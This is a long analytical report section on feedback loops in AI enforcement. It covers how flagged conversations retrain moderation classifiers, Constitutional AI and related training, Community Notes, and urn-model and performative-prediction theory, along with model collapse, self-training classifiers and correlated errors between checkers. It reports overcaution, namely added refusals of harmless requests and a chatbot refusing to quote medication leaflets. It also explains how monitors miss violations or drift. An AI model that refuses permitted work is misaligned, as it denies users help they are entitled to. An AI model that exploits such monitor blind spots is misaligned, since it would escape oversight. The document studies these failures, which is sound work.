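Anthropic's terms clearly permit this route. Under the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, consumers can opt out of having their conversations train Anthropic's models, except for conversations flagged for safety review. The company will still use those for "model improvement" to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research. ThePrint's *Claude maker Anthropic to ask some users for govt-issued IDs* (2026) reported the same exception, which remained in the version dated 10 September, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*.

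An older Anthropic page, *Data input controls and audit*, already made this exception, allowing flagged conversations to train models for the trust and safety team. The July policy describes the models more specifically, as "internal classification and generative models". The classification models enforce the rules or are parts of systems that do. The generative models might write artificial violations for training, or judge cases and explain their verdicts, but the policy gives no detail. It also does not state that flagged conversations train Claude itself, although "model improvement" is broad enough to include that.

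Under these terms, when users opt out, Anthropic may still train on their flagged conversations and any they report, but not on their ordinary ones. The usable data from this group is therefore largely suspected violations, much like the flagged-only training set that made the health company's classifier worse. Anthropic could balance it with ordinary conversations from users who allow training. The terms do not specify whether it does so, or whether a person confirms each flag before it becomes a training label.

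OpenAI's terms differ. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* names only one exception to a consumer's opt-out, which is that OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to keep content and account data after a ban, with no fixed time limit, but states no exception to the opt-out for flagged content. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes classifiers and reasoning models that find possible violations, staff who may review them, and the reversal of decisions after successful appeals, but does not mention training. OpenAI may still train on flagged conversations from users who have not opted out, since its general permission would cover them.

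OpenAI disclosed more about its methods a few years ago. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company retrained its moderation classifier on real traffic. The latest version of the classifier first scored a large random sample. The researchers then selected some cases at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain, and people labelled them.

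Random selection alone would have been very inefficient. Only 0.04 per cent of the sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent involved hateful threats, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about four of the first and two of the second. Using the classifier to choose cases found up to 22 times as many examples of undesired content as random selection. This is a good reason to use an old classifier to help select its successor's training data, as long as it does not also label that data.

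Markov and colleagues also had to check the annotators' labels. For each category, they audited ten samples that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier scored as more likely than not to be undesired. They didn't audit at random because nearly all content was harmless and easy to label, which would have made the annotators look highly accurate. The second group helped them estimate how many violations the annotators had missed, but only among content that the classifier had scored highly. Violations with low scores could enter the training data mainly through the random sample, which would contain few of them because violations were so rare.

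The team looked for wrong labels by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half, and using each model to score the other half. Cases where the model's score conflicted with the existing label became candidates for review. People audited some of these, and if more than 30 per cent were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the candidates. A similar rule at the health company would have caught the leaflet error, since reviewers reversed 62 per cent of the flags they read.

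### Training the governed model on verdicts

An enforcer's verdicts can also change the model it judges. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback when an AI system assigns the scores and people do not correct them case by case.

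Anthropic helped establish the method in 2022 with Constitutional AI. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a list of principles, then trained on the rewrites. Next, it produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the answer in each pair that better followed a principle. These choices trained a preference model, which gives every answer a score *r* and estimates the probability that answer A beats answer B as 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent.

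Training then adjusts the chatbot to maximise the average of *r* minus *βD*, where *r* is its score, *D* measures how far its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. People wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness, while the AI judge compared answers for harm.

If the health company used its classifier as the judge, the chatbot would again learn to refuse instead of quoting leaflets. This would happen even without enforcement records, because the classifier can judge new answers to practice questions. With records, the company could pair flagged and unflagged answers to the same question and treat the unflagged answer as the preferred one. The mathematics would be the same, but errors from real use would now count as preferences.

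One model can do much of this work. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to turn Claude's constitution into training material. Opus extracted principles from the constitution, invented situations that put pressure on each one, and wrote conversations and short stories in which an AI behaves well. A fresh copy of Opus rewrote the conversation prompts to make them more realistic, and the responses were generated again with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Opus then scored the documents for quality and consistency with the constitution, and the researchers filtered them. This produced about 18,000 documents.

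Lowet and Kurzeja trained small add-ons for other models to predict the text of the documents, without using reinforcement learning. Opus's scores therefore determined what stayed in the corpus but were not used to reward particular answers. They also built a second corpus from a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical principles, trained matching add-ons on it, and subtracted these from the first set, which removed effects that came only from the documents' style.

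The resulting add-ons improved one small model's resistance to attacks spread over several conversation turns by about 30 percentage points. They also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Other Claude models graded most of these tests, including Haiku 4.5 for successful attacks and Sonnet 5 for unnecessary refusals, and people checked a subset of the attack grades. The experiment therefore used AI judges both to select the training data and to measure the result.

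The researchers had first trained the add-ons on harmful requests that a model refused and attacks that succeeded, which are closer to what an enforcement record contains, but these add-ons generalised poorly to new attacks. This was one experiment on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may give different results. Still, it suggests that developers may need enforcement records more for improving a model's classifiers than for shaping its behaviour.

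It is also unclear whether companies use records from customers' conversations in this way. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on conversations from users who have not opted out, but does not explain whether flagging a conversation affects how the model learns from it. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that the teams that fine-tune its models and run its safeguards receive results from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke violations. Some of those results come from outside experts, so they include information that the enforcer did not select.

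### Filtering the data for a new model

Before training a new model, developers also use classifiers to remove documents they do not want it to learn from. The classifier scores each document, and a program drops those above a threshold. Enforcement records can affect this filtering because the classifier may have been trained on them, or because the developer may exclude conversations that an enforcer flagged.

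Anthropic applies safety filters to some of its training datasets, including filters that detect child sexual abuse material. Its account does not connect these filters to records of flagged conversations. A connection is plausible, because a company that has already built a good enforcement classifier has an obvious reason to reuse it as a filter, but no company document discussed here confirms one.

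Mistakes introduced this way would be hard to trace. If the health company used its classifier to clean web pages for training, the classifier would remove those that reproduce package leaflets. A new chatbot trained on the remaining pages might give vague or wrong answers about standard doses. Unlike a refusal, such an answer looks like ordinary ignorance. Someone would have to search the discarded pages to find the cause, if the company had kept them.

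### Rewriting the standard

Staff do most of the work of revising a rule in response to enforcement records. They look for patterns in the verdicts, decide that the rule is too broad, too narrow or unclear, and write a new version. If a language model generates the classifier's training examples from the written rule, as in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a few new lines in the rule can change much of the training set.

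Anthropic regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers in response to how people use its models. OpenAI has described investigating unusual traffic from developers to learn about new kinds of abuse and improve its policies and enforcement. Both descriptions are general, and neither links a particular verdict to a particular amendment. Anthropic gives a more specific example, but it began with outside experts rather than enforcement records. Experts at Thorn, a child-protection organisation, described signals common in grooming, and Anthropic used their advice to update its classifiers and usage policy, fine-tune its models and design tests for future ones.

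The record can still influence which problems staff notice. At the health company, leaflet quotations produce 480 flags in a month, which may well lead someone to clarify the rule. Doses given in spoonfuls produce no flags, so they give the drafter no reason to add "in any unit of measurement".

Labels recorded before and after a rule change can also differ in meaning. In January 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy described systems that flag content for potentially violating its usage policy. The ConductAtlas comparison shows that by July the wording had become "for harmful content or for potentially violating our policies". The new wording may only describe the same systems more fully. But if the criteria changed, flags from the spring and autumn were assigned on different grounds, and a model trained on both needs data that shows which criteria applied to each flag.

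### When people supply the verdicts

X's Community Notes has the opposite arrangement, in which people judge what AI systems write. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. An algorithm shows a note widely only when people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. AI systems have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but human raters still decide which ones appear. Community Notes mostly concerns what people post, so it serves only as a comparison with the enforcement loop.

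*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these AI writers, which SpaceXAI runs. In June 2026 this AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that raters found helpful. It drafts notes with two versions of the Grok language model, one of which received extra training on Community Notes data. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this general kind of training under the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback".

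The problem of selective labels remains even when humans rate the notes. Smaller models, some trained on earlier ratings, choose which posts deserve a note, reject weak drafts, and delete notes that seem unlikely to succeed. Raters therefore see only what these models let through. The model that chooses posts is trained on whether each post eventually received a helpful note, so a post that needed no note and a post that nobody wrote about both count as "no".

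A note effectively needs ten ratings to qualify as helpful, and Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which raters found 13 per cent of AI-written notes helpful, against 18 per cent of human-written ones. But they also rejected only 1.1 per cent of the AI notes as unhelpful, against 4.1 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, so their lower score for helpfulness partly reflected a lack of readers. The lack of a "helpful" rating therefore doesn't show that a note is unhelpful, just as the lack of a flag doesn't show that a system complied with the rules.

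The system has information that an ordinary enforcement record lacks, because people write notes on posts that the AI writer skipped. When raters find these notes helpful, the model that chooses posts learns that it should have picked those posts. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 30 per cent had only human-written notes and 42 per cent had only AI-written ones, so this correction depends on people continuing to write notes.

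*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a related feature, Collaborative Notes, in which contributors rate an AI-written draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The AI can use these suggestions to revise the draft. A suggestion such as "the figure is from the wrong year" gives the model much more information than a low rating would.

### Which links have evidence

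The evidence for private companies is uneven, and there is even less for public regulators. Public descriptions of AI use at the FDA, the FCA and the CFTC include no case of a regulator training a model on its enforcement records, but they do not rule it out. The FDA's assurance about Elsa's training data, for example, covers industry submissions but not the agency's own inspection findings. The European AI Office's powers are so new that it can have few enforcement records yet.

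| Link | Evidence | Where people enter |
|---|---|---|
| AI checks an AI system against a written rule | Documented at Anthropic and OpenAI | They write the rule, set the threshold and review some flags |
| The company stores the results | Documented at Anthropic and OpenAI | Reviews and appeals can correct some verdicts |
| Records retrain the enforcer | Permitted by Anthropic's terms; Markov and colleagues documented a version at OpenAI in 2022 | People labelled the selected cases at OpenAI; Anthropic's terms do not specify |
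| New AI verdicts shape a governed model | Documented in Constitutional AI and by Lowet and Kurzeja | They write the constitution and check some results |
| Stored verdicts on customers' conversations train a governed model | Plausible but undisclosed | Unknown |
| Enforcement records shape the filters for a new model's data | Plausible but undisclosed | Unknown |
| Records lead to a new version of the standard | Documented in general terms at Anthropic and OpenAI | Staff interpret the record and write the rule |
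| A public regulator's enforcement records train AI models | Absent from public accounts of the FDA, FCA and CFTC | Officials make the enforcement decisions |

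## How errors grow when enforcement chooses its own evidence

An enforcement record includes violations only from places where someone looked for them. If a company uses that record to decide where to look next, a small early difference in recorded violations can widen with each round, even when every entry is correct. The clearest mathematical account of this is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), a study of software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

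### Two areas and one patrol

The model has two areas, A and B, and an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send their only patrol to the area it represents and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the patrol goes to A. Ensign and colleagues want each area to get the same share of patrols as it has of crime. They assume patrols find crime at the true rate, so the urn never contains a false entry.

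If crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols should divide evenly, but the urn has no tendency towards an even split. If 60 per cent of the balls are red, the patrol goes to A 60 per cent of the time, and on average 60 per cent of the new balls are red too. The share of red balls changes only by chance, and each new ball changes it less because the urn is fuller, so the share settles at a random value.

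The starting counts determine how likely each long-run split is, according to a beta distribution. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The two areas of Oakland, California, with the most incidents in the historical data had 609 and 379. Starting from those counts, the first area's share would very probably stay within about three percentage points of 62 per cent, even if the true rates were equal. A longer history makes the long-run share easier to predict but does not bring it closer to the true one.

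Now suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10 per cent of its visits to A and 11 per cent of its visits to B. If *x* is the share of red balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is 0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)), which is always a little less than *x*. When *x* is 50 per cent, the chance is 47.6 per cent, and when *x* is 10 per cent, it is 9.2 per cent. New balls therefore push the red share towards zero. In the limit every patrol goes to B, although A has 48 per cent of the crime.

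That limit can be very far away. By the same rule, the black balls must multiply about 2,000-fold before the ratio of red to black halves. If the rates were 10 and 20 per cent, a fourfold increase would be enough. A company whose review followed this pattern might therefore see the ratio between two kinds of violation drift slowly if their rates were similar, and much faster if the rates differed a lot.

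Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland areas, using estimates of drug use as the true rates and giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. At those rates, the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share moved towards 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

### How much outside reports help

Residents also report crimes, including in areas the patrol did not visit. Let *w* be the weight of these reports in the record and 1 − *w* the weight of the patrol's own finds. The urn settles when the red share of new balls equals the red share already in it, which happens at

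*x* = (1 + *κ*)/2 − √(((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *λκ*)

Here *λ* is A's true share of crime, and *κ* is the total weighted rate of reports divided by the weighted difference between what patrols find in B and in A. If reports and finds both occur at rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B and carry equal weight, *κ* is (0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.01), or 21, and *λ* is 0.10 / 0.21, or 0.476. The formula then gives 11 − √(121 − 10), so A gets 46.4 per cent of patrols. In the table, only the weight changes.

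| Weight of outside reports | *κ* | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no patrol finds counted | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 21 | 46.4% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 37.6% |
| 5% | 1.1 | 29.0% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

Even a modest weight on outside reports prevents most of the distortion, but some remains unless the police ignore the patrol's finds or the two areas have the same rate. This follows from rewriting the formula as *λ* − *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)/*κ*, where the left side is A's shortfall. The shortfall is larger when the areas differ more. At rates of 10 and 20 per cent and equal weights, A gets 27 per cent of patrols instead of 33. Ensign and colleagues see this as a difficulty because predicting where to send patrols is useful only when areas differ.

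These figures assume that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. If residents of A reported it at half that rate, A would get about 30 per cent of patrols at equal weights instead of 46. Outside reports can therefore add their own bias, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting is uneven.

### Discounting what the patrol was likely to find

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the record by discarding some of the crimes the patrol finds. The police keep each crime with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other area. Suppose the patrol goes to area A on 90 days out of 100 and to area B on the other 10, and finds a crime on a tenth of its visits to each. It finds nine crimes in A and one in B. The police keep each crime from A with a probability of 0.1 and the one from B with a probability of 0.9. On average, this leaves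 0.9 of a crime from each area, so the record correctly shows equal rates.

Survey statisticians get the same result without discarding any cases. They weight each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Outside reports don't need this adjustment because they don't depend on where the patrol went.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system for predicting crime, by filtering its input without changing the software. They simulated one year 300 times. Without the correction, PredPol's allocations fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right shares. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right shares.

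The correction works only if the police know how likely they were to visit each area, and that chance must be above zero. If the urn contains no red balls, the patrol never visits A, so there are no finds from A to reweight. Random audits can solve this by giving every area some chance of a visit.

### From patrols to reviewers

In AI enforcement, the areas correspond to types of behaviour, and the patrol corresponds to review effort, such as human reviewers' hours or the budget for expensive AI audits. The other assumptions fit AI enforcement less well.

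| In the urn model | In AI enforcement | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Past finds decide the next visit | The types with most confirmed violations get most review | Only if the company allocates review this way |
| Patrols find crime at the true rate | Reviewers recognise every violation and never see one that isn't there | Poorly, since people and AI judges make both mistakes |
| Crime rates stay the same | The governed model breaks the rule equally often in every round | Poorly, since the company retrains the model |
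| Residents report crime at the true rate | Users complain about all types of violation equally | Poorly, since some users want the forbidden answer |

The health company's case shows where the urn model is accurate. The company's reviewers confirmed 30 violations in the first month, and none involved a dose given in spoonfuls. If the company divided its next round of review according to those confirmations, spoonful doses would start with no balls in the urn and would get no reviewers, however common they became. A single complaint from a poison-control centre would be enough to add the first ball.

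False entries make the problem worse than in the policing model. If nobody checks the flags, the urn follows the rate of flags rather than the rate of violations. Suppose the enforcer flags 6 per cent of cases of a harmless behaviour and 5 per cent of cases of a harmful one. In the limit, all review goes to the harmless behaviour.

Changes in the governed model can have the opposite effect. When reviewers find many violations of one type, the company can train the chatbot to stop committing them. Fewer new violations of that type are then recorded, and reviewers can shift their attention to other types as old records expire. The urn model leaves this out because its patrols record crime without preventing any.

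The patrol analogy doesn't apply to an enforcer that scans everything, because a classifier that reads all 10,000 conversations doesn't choose where to look. It can still go wrong if its own verdicts become the labels for its next version, but explaining that requires a different theory.

### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses models that change the data they later learn from. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the thing predicted. For example, a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers and makes the traffic heavier.

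Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *D*(*θ*) for the data that result from using the model. The company trains a model, uses it, collects the new data, finds the parameters that fit them best, and starts again. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

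*ε* < *γ*/*β*

The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness *β* limits how much a change in the data or the parameters can alter the direction in which training moves the model. *γ* measures how sharply the model's error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. Retraining therefore settles when changes to the model shift the data only slightly and the error rises sharply away from the best fit.

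Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is one half, five rounds remove at least about 97 per cent of the distance.

If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such sudden changes in outcome commonly arise when people act on a prediction only above a threshold, which is how most enforcers decide what to flag.

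The health company could produce a similar cycle. A classifier that looks for milligrams trains the chatbot to use spoonfuls. If the company then retrains the classifier only on the newest conversations, the classifier starts detecting spoonfuls but stops detecting milligrams, so the chatbot can return to milligrams. Keeping the older examples in the training set would break the cycle.

The original proof also doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, whose error can have many separate low points. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that some of them converge, using a different measure of sensitivity. Neither proof guarantees that a commercial enforcer will converge.

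### Stable and still wrong

Even when retraining settles on a model, it may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70 per cent when the forecast is 50 per cent, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point added to the forecast. Retraining moves the forecast from 50 to 70, then to 74, then to 74.8, and finally to 75 per cent. The coin then lands heads exactly 75 per cent of the time, so the record contains no evidence that another forecast would be better.

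A forecast of 83 per cent would nevertheless have a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. It is a little too high, but it pushes the coin to about 77 per cent heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A model can therefore reduce its error either by predicting the world better or by making the world easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call the first learning and the second steering.

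The health company's flags also fell through steering when its chatbot stopped quoting leaflets, since the classifier understood the rule no better than before.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to change them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates this in a recommender system that starts out unbiased. Its recommendations make users more or less likely to click, and it retrains on the clicks. After about 10,000 steps, its estimates of users' real interests settle roughly 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

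Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models lie close together when feedback is weak and the error is well behaved, which is somewhat reassuring. But their theory measures error against actual outcomes. In an enforcement record, the only outcome may be the enforcer's own verdict, and a classifier that always agrees with itself would then have no measured error, whatever it flags.

### Keeping the original data

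Model collapse is a related problem in generative models, which produce text or images and may later train on them. Each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous one's output, so it can miss rare cases and pass on a narrower range. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) summarises earlier findings that such loops make models lose rare cases and disproportionately worsen how they represent minority groups.

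The main reply is that early studies replaced all the old data in every generation, which developers need not do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of short stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size to train the next. The error rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

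The same difference appeared in models that generate the shapes of molecules. For images of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline. The error still rose, and small details such as glasses gradually disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explain the difference with a simple linear model. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* generations is proportional to *n*. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only one of many, and the error that generation *i* adds shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*². The total is therefore proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds *π*²/6, or about 1.64.

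*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) explains that the error can stay bounded even though the original data make up only a tenth of the training set after ten generations and a hundredth after a hundred.

This reply has exceptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others collapse severely anyway. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count error as collapse only if it keeps growing, while other researchers also count a limited loss of quality or variety.

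*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious exception for enforcement, in which a verifier chooses which synthetic examples to keep. Such filtering is a common remedy for collapse, and it works if the verifier's reference data cover the full range of real data. The paper studies verifiers whose reference data cover only part of that range, such as a hospital that compares synthetic records with those of its own patients. In the paper's mathematical model, the verifier keeps the examples closest to a preferred target. The average then moves to that target and the variety shrinks towards zero, even when all earlier data stay in the training set.

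The proof assumes bell-shaped data and a simple scoring rule, so it does not predict how fast a language model's output would narrow. But the mechanism closely resembles what happens when an enforcer filters training data. If the health company repeatedly trained its chatbot on the chatbot's own answers that passed the classifier, answers quoting leaflets would become rarer, and keeping the original conversations might not prevent this.

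For a classifier like the health company's, where the errors are in the verdicts, the original data worth keeping are labels that people have checked. If the enforcer produced the first batch of labels, keeping every batch would preserve the enforcer's first mistakes.

### Classifiers that train on their own labels

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) ran one of the most direct tests of a moderation classifier that learns from its own verdicts. They trained BERT, a small language model, to detect hate speech in one collection of social media posts, then adapted it to another collection without any human labels from the new one. They used three collections, which gave six combinations of starting and new collection. People wrote the posts, so the experiment tests a comparable loop, not the enforcement of rules on AI.

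In each round, BERT labelled the new posts, and the researchers kept the labels with a confidence score of at least 85 per cent. They then retrained the original version of BERT on those posts and repeated the process up to six times. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

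Self-training, in which a model retrains on its own confident labels, lowered the average AUC from 0.672 to 0.647. The AUC fell in three of the six combinations, with the largest drop from 0.655 to 0.573, and rose in one, from 0.690 to 0.715. In the other two, none of BERT's labels were confident enough to use for retraining. The harm was moderate, and there was no runaway collapse.

Labels from other sources did much better.

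| What BERT trained on | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| No labels from the new collection | 0.672 |
| Its own confident labels | 0.647 |
| Its own labels where a larger model, LLaMA-3, most agreed | 0.778 |
| LLaMA-3's confident labels | 0.861 |
| 2,000 human labels alone | 0.891 |
| AI labels and 2,000 human labels | 0.914 |

The last figure is slightly optimistic because Shubeli and colleagues picked the best method for each combination after seeing the test results. The best single way of choosing posts for human labelling reached 0.906.

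LLaMA-3's labels helped even though many were wrong. Its confident labels were wrong 7 per cent of the time in one collection, 24 per cent in another and 35 per cent in the third, where 99 per cent of the errors were false positives. OLMo-1B, an even weaker model, had an average AUC of 0.654 on its own, but BERT reached 0.766 after training on OLMo-1B's labels. A second model can contribute useful information without being very accurate, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

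BERT's average AUC also rose from 0.672 to 0.765 with just 200 human labels and no AI labels. Adding 200 human labels to LLaMA-3's labels raised the average only from 0.861 to 0.865. Choosing posts on which BERT and LLaMA-3 disagreed was an efficient way to find errors, since LLaMA-3 had mislabelled 40 per cent of those posts, against 26 per cent of randomly chosen ones. But the benefit did not always carry over to new data. On one collection's official test set, the tested combination of human and AI labels did worse than LLaMA-3 alone, even with 2,000 human labels.

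*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), from the software company FlowX.AI, tested a more favourable arrangement, in which a stronger AI judge labels the cases that are difficult for a cheap classifier. After one round of training on the judge's labels, the classifier's unaided accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics rose from 66.1 to 71.8 per cent. A judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each produced the same gain. The judges were right on about 84 per cent of the difficult articles, so the classifier was learning from labels more accurate than its own.

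Răduță and colleagues then deliberately mislabelled 60 per cent of the business articles in the training data. The classifier's score for that topic, which combines how many of the business articles it finds with how often it is right when it labels an article as business, fell from 0.609 to 0.345. An automatic check on a fixed test set, which the classifier never trains on, blocked the new version. They tested this only once and did not let the incoming articles change over time. A fixed test set can reveal only the errors it covers, so the health company's test set would have to include leaflet quotations and spoonful doses.

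*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains why such a test set must stay separate. Adding a system's own results to its training data amplifies one bias, and adding them to the test data strengthens another, which can hide the first.

Optimising the wrong measure can make an AI judge worse even when the human labels are correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI judge that rated software on a five-point scale and differed from human experts by 0.96 points on average. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions and kept whichever version brought its ratings closest to the experts'. The resulting instructions made the judge give everything a 3. The average error fell to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the experts' average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been, but the judge no longer distinguished good software from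 bad.

Other developers retrain on known mistakes instead of confident verdicts. In *BingoGuard* (2025), a safety classifier judges AI answers written to be harmful, and those it wrongly passes replace easier examples in the next round of training. This counteracts the classifier's blind spots, but only because the labels come from how the answers were produced. Some of those answers turn out to be harmless, so the method also adds some wrong labels. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) describes a content-safety model in commercial use that learns from operators' corrections, from false alarms and misses found in quality checks, and from successful attempts to evade it. Its developers call this a closed loop, but it is fairly open by the definition used here.

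### One classifier in several roles

An error can persist when the same classifier is used at several points in the loop. One example is Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores how toxic a text is. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. Researchers used it to filter training data for language models in 29 of those papers and to evaluate such models in 61.

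In early tests, Jigsaw found that its Perspective tool rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. If developers use Perspective to remove such sentences from the training data, the new model may learn to avoid the subject. If they then use Perspective to grade the model, the model scores better for avoiding it. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that using the tool for both purposes rewarded errors instead of catching them. They reviewed how researchers used the tool, but did not measure how much the error grew from one model to the next.

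Jigsaw also sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent, and the ranking of 37 language models changed. Labels from the two versions would be as hard to combine as labels from before and after a rule change.

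### When errors grow, hold or fade

How an enforcer's error changes over time depends mainly on where the next labels come from and whether they cover the cases it gets wrong. In the health company's flagged-only training set, 90 per cent of the leaflet quotations were still wrongly labelled "violation" after review. If a classifier treats all these quotations alike and flags whatever is more likely than not a violation, correcting twice as many labels would not change its flags, because 80 per cent of the labels would still be wrong. The wrong flags would continue until reviewers corrected more than half of the labels, and would then all stop at once.

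A real classifier would probably change less abruptly, but the example shows why a little extra review may seem useless even when slightly more would work. A reviewer who noticed that all the reversals involved leaflets could relabel the whole group without reading half the flags.

Errors grow when the enforcer's own selections or confident verdicts supply most of the next training set and the next version generalises from the enforcer's mistakes. They also grow, though sometimes slowly, when review effort goes to the areas where violations were found before. The policing model and the work on biased selection prove that both mechanisms can occur under their assumptions. The BERT experiment found a moderate loss over a few rounds, and only in some combinations.

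Errors persist at a steady rate when retraining reaches a stable model, as it does once the classifier flags every leaflet quotation. The monthly figures would then look reassuringly constant. Adding more AI judges may not reveal the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that AI systems that evaluate one another can agree more and more closely while drifting away from human judgment.

Errors fade when labels from a better or sufficiently different source reach the misjudged cases, or when the company fixes the behaviour that produced the violations. The experiment with BERT suggests that this need not take many labels, since 200 human labels clearly improved BERT even without labels from another model. Correcting flags would still not help with the spoonful doses, because the classifier never flags them.

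## Shared errors and models trained to satisfy their judge

A second AI checker could flag the spoonful doses that the health company's classifier misses, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of every 100 violations. If their errors are independent, the second checker misses a fifth of the 20 that got past the first, so 4 escape both. If their errors are identical, all 20 escape both, even though the company is paying for a second checker.

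Two independent checkers can also produce more wrong flags than one. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant cases and the company acts whenever either one flags, together they wrongly flag 9.75 per cent. If the company acted only when both flagged a case, wrong flags would fall to 0.25 per cent, but 36 of the 100 violations would get through. Two identical checkers would perform the same as one under either rule.

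### How to measure shared mistakes

Counting how often two checkers agree exaggerates their similarity, because accurate checkers often agree just by being right. A measure called error consistency, which researchers designed to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. Let *c*_obs be the share of cases on which both checkers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

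*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

and error consistency is

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

A *k* of 0 means the checkers' mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and a *k* of 1 means the checkers are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. For two checkers that each catch 80 of 100 violations, *c*_exp is 0.68. If 12 violations escape both checkers, 72 are caught by both, so *c*_obs is 0.84 and *k* is 0.5.

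| *k* | Violations that escape both | Escapes estimated by assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

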